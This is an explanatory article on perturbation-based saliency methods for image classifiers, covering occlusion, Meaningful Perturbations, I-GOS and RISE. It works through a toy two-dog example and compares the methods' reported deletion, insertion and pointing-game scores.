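# Perturbation-based saliency maps for image classifiers: how RISE and Extremal Perturbations find the regions that drive predictions

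## How hiding parts of an image shows what a classifier used

A perturbation-based saliency map shows which parts of an image a classifier relied on. To make one, a researcher hides or alters part of the image, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. Parts that change the output a lot when hidden or altered get high values on the map, and parts that don't change it get values near zero. Medicine uses visual explanations of this general kind the most. *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) selected 83 papers for close reading, and 18 came from healthcare, more than from any other field.

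An image classifier takes an image of fixed size and returns one number for each class it can recognize. A typical example is the network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its last step, called softmax, turns raw values into probabilities that add up to 1. Some researchers explain a class's probability and others explain its raw value. The target score is whichever of the two is being explained.

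A saliency map is an array of numbers, with the same height and width as the image, showing how much each pixel or region mattered to one target score. Each map is specific to one image, one classifier and one class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Inspecting the network directly can't provide the same information, for two reasons given in Bau's course notes *Salience Maps* (2024): the computation is long and hard to follow, and its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually.

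There are two main ways to compute such a map, and *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) groups methods by which one they use. Backpropagation methods work backwards through the network from the target score. The simplest computes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used backpropagation method, takes the grids of activations in a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the target score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. These methods are fast, but they need access to the network's internals.

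A gradient also shows less about an individual image than it seems to. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one.

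Perturbation methods change an image enough to remove something from it, then compare the classifier's scores before and after. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. The simplest perturbation methods are "black-box", meaning that they need only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Fong and Vedaldi's method also uses gradients to decide where to perturb the image, so Li and colleagues' description of perturbation methods as truly "black-box" does not apply to all of them.

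### Masks and fill-in values

A classifier has no setting for "this pixel is missing". Every position in the input must hold some value, so hiding a pixel always means putting something else there. The usual notation has three ingredients: the image x, a mask m and a fill-in value r. The mask is an array of numbers from 0 to 1 laid over the image, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 hides it. The masked image is, at every pixel,

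masked image = m × x + (1 − m) × r

If a pixel has brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the grey fill-in is 120, the pixel stays at 200 when m = 1 and becomes 120 when m = 0. When m = 0.25, it becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140, a quarter of the way from the grey to the original.

The fill-in value can be a single colour or vary from pixel to pixel. Fong and Vedaldi consider an average colour, random noise and a blurred version of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses black, so r is zero and the formula reduces to m × x. Covert and colleagues also list methods that average the output over many possible replacements, and others that train a separate model for every set of missing features. The choice affects the map, sometimes badly, but doesn't change the masking formula.

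Fong and Vedaldi use masks in two games. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the target score high when everything else is hidden. This part is enough evidence by itself. In the deletion game, the goal is to find the smallest part whose removal lowers the score, which is evidence the classifier cannot do without. Removing a region destroys the score exactly when the rest of the image is not enough to maintain it, but the smallest regions found in the two games can be quite different. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gave sparser explanations, because it took fewer pixels to disrupt the evidence for a class than to preserve it.

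### Occlusion

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced to test whether a network identifies the object's location or just uses its surroundings. The method runs the classifier on the original image and records the target score, then covers a small square with grey, runs the classifier again and records the drop in score. The square moves by a few pixels (the stride) and the process repeats until the whole image has been covered. In the notation above, each run uses a mask that is 0 inside the square and 1 outside. Plotting each drop at its square's position gives the saliency map. Where squares overlap, Li and colleagues give each pixel the average drop from all the squares that covered it.

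Zeiler and Fergus show three photographs. The first is of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the grey square covered the dog's face and stayed high for most other positions. They also recorded the most probable class at each position, which became "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but left the ball in view. In the second photograph, of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The third contained several objects, and the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

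The last two photographs show why it is worth measuring the classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus also located the strongest internal feature in a late layer of the network. It responded to the text on the car's bodywork and to people's faces in the third photograph, so someone who looked only at that feature would have named the wrong part of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the model localises objects. Three photographs are too few to establish how often it does so, but they show that a classifier's output can depend on a small part of the scene, which Bau says was surprising at the time.

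The size of the square limits what the map can show. A square much smaller than the cue leaves most of the cue in view, so the score may barely change. A large square covers the cue from many positions, so the cue appears spread over a wide area of the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion maps for "tiger cat" made with six square sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and settles on 35 by 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. For face-analysis networks, *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) settles on 15 by 15. Larger squares made the map fuzzier without changing its general pattern.

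*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) treats the size of the square as a more serious problem. It explains one prediction, "match stick" with probability 0.535, using squares of several sizes, and the area marked as evidence around the flame grows with the square. A reader could draw a different conclusion from each map. The two findings are compatible because changing the square's size may alter a cue's apparent extent but not its rough location. The map alone does not show how much of a bright area belongs to the cue and how much is due to the square.

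Smaller squares also take more computation, because they need a smaller stride to cover the image without gaps. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared occlusion with their own method, they used a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8. On an image 224 pixels wide, that gives 21 positions across and 21 down, so one map takes 441 runs of the classifier. A 15-pixel square moved one pixel at a time would take 44,100 runs.

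### The two-dog example

Using a smaller square does not solve a more basic problem, which an artificial example shows. An image is divided into four equal regions, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. A and B each contain a dog, while C and D contain only background. The classifier's score for "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and each region is either wholly visible or wholly hidden. Occlusion with a square the size of one region gives the following results.

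| Hidden | Dog score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | – |
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Occlusion performs only the first five of these runs. Hiding A or B leaves the score at 0.9 because the dog in the other region is still visible. All four drops are zero, so the map is blank, even though the last row shows that the classifier depends only on the dogs. If B had contained background instead of a second dog, hiding A would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.1 and the map would have highlighted the dog in A. Adding the second dog gives the classifier more evidence for the class but removes the first dog from the map.

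A bigger square doesn't solve the problem either. To cover both A and B, a square inside the frame would have to be as wide as the image, so it would also cover C and D. The method still lacks a test of two regions together. Fong and Vedaldi criticize occlusion in general for this, because it hides fixed regions one at a time and so cannot account for their joint effect.

Joint effects can also make an occlusion map overcount evidence. The running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is a function that multiplies two features, both 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. The output is 1 and falls to 0 if either feature is removed. Occlusion would therefore credit each feature with a drop of 1, for a total of 2, although the output can fall by only 1. In the example with two dogs, the drops total 0, although the score could fall by 0.8. The drops on an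 occlusion map are therefore not shares of the score, because occlusion undercounts evidence that has a substitute and double-counts evidence that works only in combination.

The preservation and deletion questions work better here because both allow regions to be hidden in any combination. Preservation has two equally good answers, A alone and B alone, while the only deletion answer is A and B together. The deletion answer is larger in this image because there is a second dog. When a classifier has several independent grounds for its answer, any one of them is enough to keep the score, so all of them must be hidden to destroy it. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* generally found the reverse, with deletion answers smaller than preservation answers.

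### Why no method can try every mask

With four regions, we can easily solve this problem by trying every mask. Each region is either shown or hidden, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 masks. Twelve of them leave a dog in view and score 0.9, and the other four score 0.1. We can answer any question about how the classifier uses the four regions from these 16 scores.

Another method, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, divides the credit fairly among the regions. Each region's credit is the rise in score it brings when the regions are uncovered one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever dog is uncovered first raises the score by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so A and B get 0.4 each, while C and D get 0. These credits add up to the full 0.8 rise in score.

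But the number of masks doubles with every region added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, which means over a million masks. A coarse 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions and about 563 trillion masks. At a thousand classifier runs a second, one image would take nearly 18,000 years. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image can be on or off separately, the number of masks has more than 15,000 digits, not counting masks with values between 0 and 1.

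Every practical method therefore tries only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and much of the difference between methods is in how they choose them. Occlusion tries the masks that hide one square. Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbations adjusts a single mask by gradient descent, while Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE draws masks at random and averages over them. Covert and colleagues describe 26 methods, including these, by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to watch, and how to turn the results into a value for each feature. For the last choice, occlusion removes features individually, which fails on the two dogs.

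### Three ways to score a map

Different methods give different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to compare them. They most want faithfulness, the degree to which a map shows what the classifier used rather than what looks right to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues propose two scores for faithfulness, both of which use the map only to rank pixels from most to least important.

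The deletion test starts with the full image and blacks out a fixed number of pixels at each step, beginning with those the map ranks as most important, until none are left. The classifier runs after every step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the target score plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the pixels that matter most to the classifier first, the curve falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

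The insertion score reverses this process, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the original pixels in the map's order. The score is again the area under the curve, but here higher is better because it means the curve rises early. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blur rather than a plain canvas so that the first restored patches do not stand out as sharp-edged shapes.

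Suppose that a map ranks the regions of the two-dog image A, B, C, D. Deletion starts with the full image and hides one region at a time in that order, giving dog scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.40. Insertion starts with everything hidden and restores the regions in the same order, giving scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and an area of 0.80.

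| Ranking, most important first | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The ranking that puts background first does worst on both deletion and insertion. The middle ranking, which puts one dog first and the other only after some background, loses on deletion but not on insertion. The two games differ in the same way, since revealing one dog is enough to raise the score but lowering it requires hiding both. The blank occlusion map ranks nothing, so its scores would depend entirely on how ties were broken.

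Petsiuk and colleagues tested occlusion on ImageNet photographs with the standard network ResNet50, and report an average deletion score of 0.1421 and an average insertion score of 0.6618. Grad-CAM did slightly better on both measures in the same test, with 0.1232 and 0.6766. These scores can be compared only with others from the same set-up. Li and colleagues, for instance, subtract the starting image's score at every step of insertion, which lowers the result for every map.

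The pointing game compares the map with human annotation instead. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for photographs in which people had marked the objects with boxes or outlines. If the highest point of the map for a given class lies on a marked object of that class, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. Accuracy for a class is the fraction of hits, and the final score is the mean over classes. If the maps for "dog" hit 8 times out of 10 and those for "cat" 3 times out of 5, the class accuracies are 80% and 60%, and the score is 70%. Averaging over classes stops common classes from dominating. Pooling all 15 images would give 73%, because "dog" has more images.

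In the two-dog image, a map scores a hit if it peaks anywhere on either dog. It does not have to cover the whole dog or find both. Zhang and colleagues also widen each marked region by 15 pixels, to be fair to methods with coarse maps. Their baseline, which always points at the centre of the image, scores 69.5% on the test images of PASCAL VOC07, where objects are often large and central, and 27.7% on the more crowded scenes of MS COCO.

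## Meaningful Perturbations: learning one mask by gradient descent

Occlusion misses the two dogs because it fixes in advance which masks to try. Fong and Vedaldi's method, Meaningful Perturbations, learns the mask instead. It starts from one mask and adjusts it a few hundred times to find a small region whose removal lowers the target score as much as possible. Every part of the mask can change at once, so the method can hide two regions together. In the paper's opening example, the learned mask blurs part of a photograph and the probability of "flute" falls from 0.9973 to 0.0007. The finished mask is the saliency map, with values near 0 marking the region that mattered.

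### The objective

The method looks for the mask that makes this total as small as possible:

total = target score of the masked image + λ₁ × amount hidden + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

The target score alone would be a poor guide, because hiding the whole image lowers it sharply without showing which regions matter. The size penalty therefore sums 1 − m over the mask, so it grows as more cells are hidden, and λ₁ sets its weight in the objective.

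The smoothness penalty, called total variation, compares each mask value with its neighbours, raises the differences to a power and adds them up. Fong and Vedaldi usually use the third power, which penalises abrupt edges much more than gradual ones. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop in four steps of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The penalty therefore favours one compact region with soft edges over a scatter of dots.

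The search uses gradient descent, with backpropagation giving the gradient of the total with respect to every mask value. Each step lowers a mask value if hiding a little more there would reduce the score by more than it would increase the penalties, and raises it otherwise. The gradient depends on what the mask already hides, so it has to be recomputed after each step. Fong and Vedaldi take 300 steps per image. For the preservation game, they reverse the sign of the score and penalize what the mask keeps.

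### Masks that fool the network without hiding the object

A mask with a separate value for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 adjustable numbers, enough to change the classifier's prediction without hiding the object. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with faint added patterns that people barely notice but that change the network's answer. A mask can create such patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to zero. In another, it put sharp-edged shapes in the sky next to a maypole without removing the pole, and the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to zero. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that leaves a tabby cat looking almost untouched, although the classifier no longer recognizes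 it.

The size penalty does little to prevent this, because faint changes barely increase it. Hiding every pixel by 2% adds the same penalty as completely hiding 2% of the pixels. The resulting mask is a good solution to the optimization problem, but it shows how the network behaves on strange images instead of what it used in an ordinary one.

Fong and Vedaldi address this by learning a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, which they enlarge by a factor of eight and blur. This leaves 784 numbers to adjust and prevents the mask from containing fine detail. At each step they also shift the mask by a random 0 to 3 pixels, so patterns that work only in exact alignment with the image stop being effective. They fill the hidden area with a blurred copy of the image because flat colour and noise make it easier to produce sharp artificial contrasts.

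Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect of the smoothness penalty by removing it from I-GOS, their variant of the method. With a 224 by 224 mask, the average insertion score fell from 0.5246 to 0.3712, while the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308. A mask can get a good deletion score by either hiding the object or introducing an artefact, because both lower the class score. A mask that relies on an artefact gets a worse insertion score, because restoring the few pixels the artefact disturbed does not bring the object back. With a 28 by 28 mask, the insertion score fell only from 0.5701 to 0.5181, presumably because a coarse grid already rules out most artefacts.

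### What the learned masks found

To check that their masks were not artefacts of this kind, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the masks for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced them to on-or-off shapes and applied them with blur, flat colour and noise in turn. The score dropped quickly with all three, although the masks had been learned using only blur. A finely tuned pattern would probably have lost its effect after these changes.

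Meaningful Perturbations also reports a test that blurs the image inside the tightest box around each map's highlighted area. Of the seven methods compared, the paper's own needed the smallest boxes on average to suppress the score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. This is weaker evidence, because the method's objective already rewards small blurred regions that lower the score.

In a photograph of a pickup truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the classifier's probability for the truck from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it to 0.018. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon lowered the probability from 0.610 to 0.015, while blurring the other box tested lowered it only to 0.351. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs for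 this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those they looked at.

Researchers can also use the maps to test a hypothesis over many images. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they compared mask values at marked eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes. In every class, the masks hid eyes more strongly than feet on average. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

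Masks for adversarial images looked abnormal, and a classifier trained only on the masks could tell adversarial images from clean ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to an adversarial image restored the network's original prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

In the pointing game on COCO photographs, the method scored 37.49%, ahead of always pointing at the centre (27.93%) but behind occlusion (44.50%). Fong and Vedaldi had not expected it to do especially well, because the smallest region that matters may be only part of the object or may lie outside it. They also found that the maps were poor for very small objects, which they attributed to the two penalties.

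### The two dogs, and how the search stalls

To apply the method to the two-dog image, we can drop the smoothness penalty and measure size as the fraction of the image hidden. The total is then the dog score plus λ times that fraction.

| Hidden | Dog score | Total | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| one dog | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.25λ | 1.15 | 1.40 |
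| both dogs | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5λ | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| everything | 0.1 | 0.1 + λ | 1.10 | 2.10 |

The best mask for this image and classifier depends on λ. When λ is below 1.6, the mask hides both dogs, which is the answer that occlusion did not find. When λ is above 1.6, it hides nothing, and the map is as blank as the one from occlusion.

Even with λ = 1, a search might not find the right answer. Hiding only one dog always makes the total worse, because it adds a penalty of 0.25λ and leaves the score at 0.9. The blank mask is therefore a local optimum, because any small change makes the total worse even though a better mask exists. A search that starts with the full image and changes one region at a time stops immediately.

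Starting with everything hidden works better here. The search restores C and D, which lowers the total, and stops at the two dogs. It also stops there when λ = 2, even though hiding nothing would be better. The answer can therefore depend on the starting point.

Fong and Vedaldi start with the smallest centred circle of blur that removes 99% of the score. Bansal and colleagues object that this strongly biases the search towards one type of explanation, and say that users usually start from a random mask instead. When Bansal and colleagues used random masks, the maps changed with the random seed. For ordinary classifiers, the maps also changed dramatically with the number of steps, which the user picks by rule of thumb.

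### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions

In concurrent work, Dabkowski and Gal called the solution to the preservation game the smallest sufficient region and the solution to the deletion game the smallest destroying region. Their photograph of seals is similar to the two-dog image. Part of one seal, including its whiskers, is enough for over 90% confidence, but destroying the prediction requires removing a much larger region.

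Such images are common. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by Qi and colleagues' research group at Oregon State University, describes a search of 5,000 ImageNet photographs on a 7 by 7 grid. A region counted as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original confidence. The review reports that about 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even when the regions could share no more than one square.

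A preservation mask will usually show only one of them. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduce a preservation method called SEAMS, whose masks for baskets of strawberries and rows of monitors keep only one or a few of the objects. They consider this correct, and it is if the mask is meant to show what is enough for the prediction. But it doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the other strawberries.

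Dabkowski and Gal want the region inside the mask to keep the score high and the rest of the image to leave it low. To avoid running a new search for every image, they train a second network, on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, to take an image and a class and output a mask in one pass. It handles more than 100 images a second. When they used the masks to draw boxes around objects, 36.9% of the boxes were wrong, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks on the same classifier. These error rates measure agreement with human annotation, not faithfulness. Each new classifier needs its own masking network, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that this network may have biases of its own.

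### I-GOS: a better direction for the search

I-GOS, a method by Qi and colleagues, keeps Fong and Vedaldi's objective but changes the direction of each step. It uses integrated gradients, an existing technique that averages the gradient along a straight line from the image to a featureless version of it. At each step, I-GOS fades the current masked image towards its blurred copy and averages the gradients at about 20 points along the way. The penalties still use the ordinary gradient.

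The two dogs show why this could help. Suppose the dogs can fade gradually and the score changes smoothly. While both dogs are clearly visible, dimming one hardly affects the score, so the ordinary gradient is close to zero. When both have almost faded out, a small change to either one does affect the score. The average includes those points, so it moves the search towards hiding A and B without pushing it towards hiding C or D.

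Qi and colleagues ran both searches on the same objective with three settings of the weights, and I-GOS reached a lower total each time (0.2241 against 0.3349 with the lightest penalties). Ordinary gradient descent had therefore missed better masks for the objective it was minimizing. I-GOS was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per image instead of 14 to 17. It still sometimes gets stuck at local optima, and it usually works badly when the classifier is wrong or its confidence is below 0.01.

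The Oregon State review adds that I-GOS still tended to find artefacts, especially with fine masks. A successor, iGOS++, also rewards masks whose highlighted region is enough by itself for the prediction, which raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% on fine grids. Its maps exposed a fault in a network that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, and the researchers confirmed that these characters alone were enough for the network to classify some patients as having the disease.

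More recent comparisons are less favorable. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each map ranked highest and filled in the rest with plausible values. For one vision transformer, a newer type of network, the correct class then had an average probability of 42.8% with iGOS++ and 56.4% with DAVE, a gradient method from 2026. SEAMS, which optimizes a mask, reached 74.2%. This suggests that mask optimization can still be competitive, although the test is close to what SEAMS optimizes.

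### Penalty weights that nothing fixes

The switch at λ = 1.6 remains even with a better search. The size weight sets how large a change in probability counts the same as hiding one cell, and neither the image nor the classifier determines that amount. Fong and Vedaldi use a size weight of 0.0001 for most of their pictures and 0.001 for the localization and pointing tests.

The usual scores are also inconclusive. Qi and colleagues report the following averages for 28 by 28 masks, where "MP" is Meaningful Perturbations.

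| Size and smoothness weights | MP deletion | MP insertion | I-GOS deletion | I-GOS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.1056 | 0.5335 | 0.0825 | 0.5418 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.1178 | 0.5307 | 0.0861 | 0.5624 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.1340 | 0.5207 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |

The lightest penalties give Meaningful Perturbations its best scores on both deletion and insertion. They also give I-GOS its best deletion score but its worst insertion score, so the choice of weights for I-GOS depends on which score matters more. Qi and colleagues used the lightest penalties for Meaningful Perturbations and the heaviest, which are a hundred times larger, for I-GOS.

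The averages change slowly as the settings vary. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), which applies a similar method to networks that label every pixel, also reports comparable performance over a broad range of settings, with higher weights giving smaller regions. Its weights were chosen by comparing the terms of the objective and looking at maps for a few images. But individual maps can change a lot even when the average is stable, which matters to someone relying on a single map to understand why a classifier made a particular decision.

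*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that there is no objective on which to base such choices, unlike in training a classifier. Some researchers have used the pointing game to make them, but most applications lack the annotations it needs. SEAMS has only one penalty weight, which Trędowicz and colleagues set to 2.0 for every network. The number of steps still matters. In a test on 100 images, the class probability with 10% of pixels kept was 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500, because a longer search produces a sparser mask that ranks fewer pixels. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces the size penalty with a fixed area and looks for the best mask of that size.

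## RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a black-box method. Petsiuk and colleagues hide random parts of the image thousands of times, record the target score each time, and give each pixel the average score from the runs in which it was visible. Because RISE does not search for a best mask, it has no penalty weights and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. However, every map takes thousands of runs and contains some random noise.

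Searches found no saliency method called "TISE", so the abbreviation is probably a typo for RISE when it appears alongside Extremal Perturbations. The closest name is TIS (Transformer Input Sampling), a different method presented in Englebert's *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023).

### The formula

Let f(m × x) be the target score of the image x under the mask m, with black as the fill-in value. Suppose for now that every mask value is either 0 or 1. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance S of a pixel as the expected score over random masks, given that the pixel is visible:

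S(pixel) = E[ f(m × x), given that m(pixel) = 1 ]

E stands for the expected value, which is a sum over all masks with each score multiplied by the probability of its mask:

S(pixel) = Σ f(m × x) × P(m, given that the pixel is visible)

A conditional probability is a joint probability divided by the probability of the condition. The joint probability of drawing mask m and having the pixel visible is P(m) if m shows the pixel and 0 if m hides it. Since m(pixel) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the product m(pixel) × P(m) covers both. The probability that the pixel is visible equals E[m(pixel)], again because m(pixel) is always 0 or 1. The sum becomes

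S(pixel) = (1 / E[m(pixel)]) × Σ f(m × x) × m(pixel) × P(m)

The sum now runs over all masks, so the same masks can be used for every pixel. The map is a weighted sum of the masks, with the target scores as weights. The higher the target score under a mask, the more that mask adds to the pixels it shows.

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE estimates the sum from N masks drawn at random:

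S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (N × E[m(pixel)])) × Σ f(mᵢ × x) × mᵢ(pixel), summed over the N masks

P(m) drops out of the average over sampled masks because more probable masks are sampled more often. If every pixel has the same chance of being visible, dividing by that chance rescales the map without changing the ranking of the pixels.

### Making the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to draw masks by switching each pixel on or off independently. Such fine masks can create adversarial patterns, as Fong and Vedaldi's did. There are also so many possible masks that a good estimate would need far more samples. A third problem is that the masks would all look much the same. With half the pixels blacked out at random, the dog would remain visible every time, so no run would test how the classifier responds without it.

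RISE therefore draws coarse masks and smooths them. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which grades smoothly from one cell's value to the next.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels, the width of one cell.
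4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier once and record the target score.
5. Repeat for all N masks, then combine the masks and scores with the formula above.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older standard network, and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. By comparison, their occlusion maps took 441 runs.

The smoothing keeps sharp edges out of the masked image, but it also gives the mask values between 0 and 1, so the derivation no longer holds exactly. Each run now counts towards a pixel in proportion to the mask's value at that pixel. The random shift keeps the grid pattern from showing up in the saliency map. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows maps made without the shift, where grid lines are still visible despite the smoothing.

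The classifier returns a score for every class on each run, so the same few thousand runs provide a map for every class. These maps are useful for examining the classifier's mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlighted a black one, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network assigned "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

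The target score can also come from models other than classifiers. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in a street scene.

### The two dogs

In the two-dog image, each of the four regions is visible with probability one half, so all 16 masks are equally likely and we can calculate the RISE values exactly. Each region is visible in eight masks.

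| Region | Masks that show it | Of these, masks with a dog in view | Average dog score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 8 | 8 | 0.9 |
| B (dog) | 8 | 8 | 0.9 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |

The weighted sum gives the same answer. The scores of the eight masks that show C add up to 6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.6. Dividing by 16 masks and then by the expected mask value of 0.5 gives 0.7.

RISE finds both dogs, whereas occlusion found neither. This is because a quarter of the masks hide both A and B, and those masks lower the average for the background.

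But C and D get 0.7 although the classifier ignores them. Three quarters of the masks that show C also show a dog, and the score that the dog produced is counted towards C. A single value on a RISE map therefore means little, and only the differences within one map are informative. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) illustrates this problem with a RISE map of a stop sign. No pixel in the map has the value 0, so it is hard to tell which parts of the image are irrelevant. The paper proposes a method called MC-RISE, which makes a separate map for each of several colours and includes a way to remove the bias.

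One simple correction is to subtract the average score over the masks that hide the region. When A is hidden, B is visible half the time and the average is 0.5, so A gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Hiding C makes no difference, so C gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. These results equal the Shapley values for this image, but the two methods can give different results. With three dogs, for example, each dog gets 0.2 from the subtraction and has a Shapley value of about 0.27.

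Extra dogs also make the RISE map fainter. The gap between dog and background is 0.4 with one dog, 0.2 with two and 0.1 with three, because fewer masks hide every dog at once. Lowering the keep probability, so that each region is visible a quarter of the time instead of half, widens the gap for two dogs from 0.2 to 0.45. But it also makes larger cues less likely to be fully visible. A cue that fills four cells is fully visible in 1 of 16 masks at a keep probability of one half, but in only 1 of 256 at one quarter. Sakowicz notes this drawback especially for small cells.

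### Results against LIME and Grad-CAM

The closest earlier method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and hides random sets of them. It then fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible, giving more influence to masks that hide fewer patches. LIME uses each patch's fitted weight as its importance.

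If we use the regions of the two-dog image as patches and give all 16 masks equal influence, the best linear fit is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each visible dog. The map is right because the background gets zero weight. But the fitted function is off by 0.2 on every mask, since it predicts 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 for zero, one and two dogs when the true scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. LIME gives more influence to masks close to the full image, which would shrink the dogs' weights because hiding one dog from the full image doesn't change the score.

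Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet photographs with two networks.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best score in every column, ahead of Grad-CAM even though Grad-CAM uses the network's internals. The lead is clearest on insertion. On deletion with VGG16, RISE beats LIME by 0.0034, and the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs was 0.0025.

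On ResNet50, RISE used 8,000 runs per image and LIME used 1,000, so some of the difference may come from extra sampling. RISE and the deletion test also both replace pixels with black, which may help RISE's deletion score.

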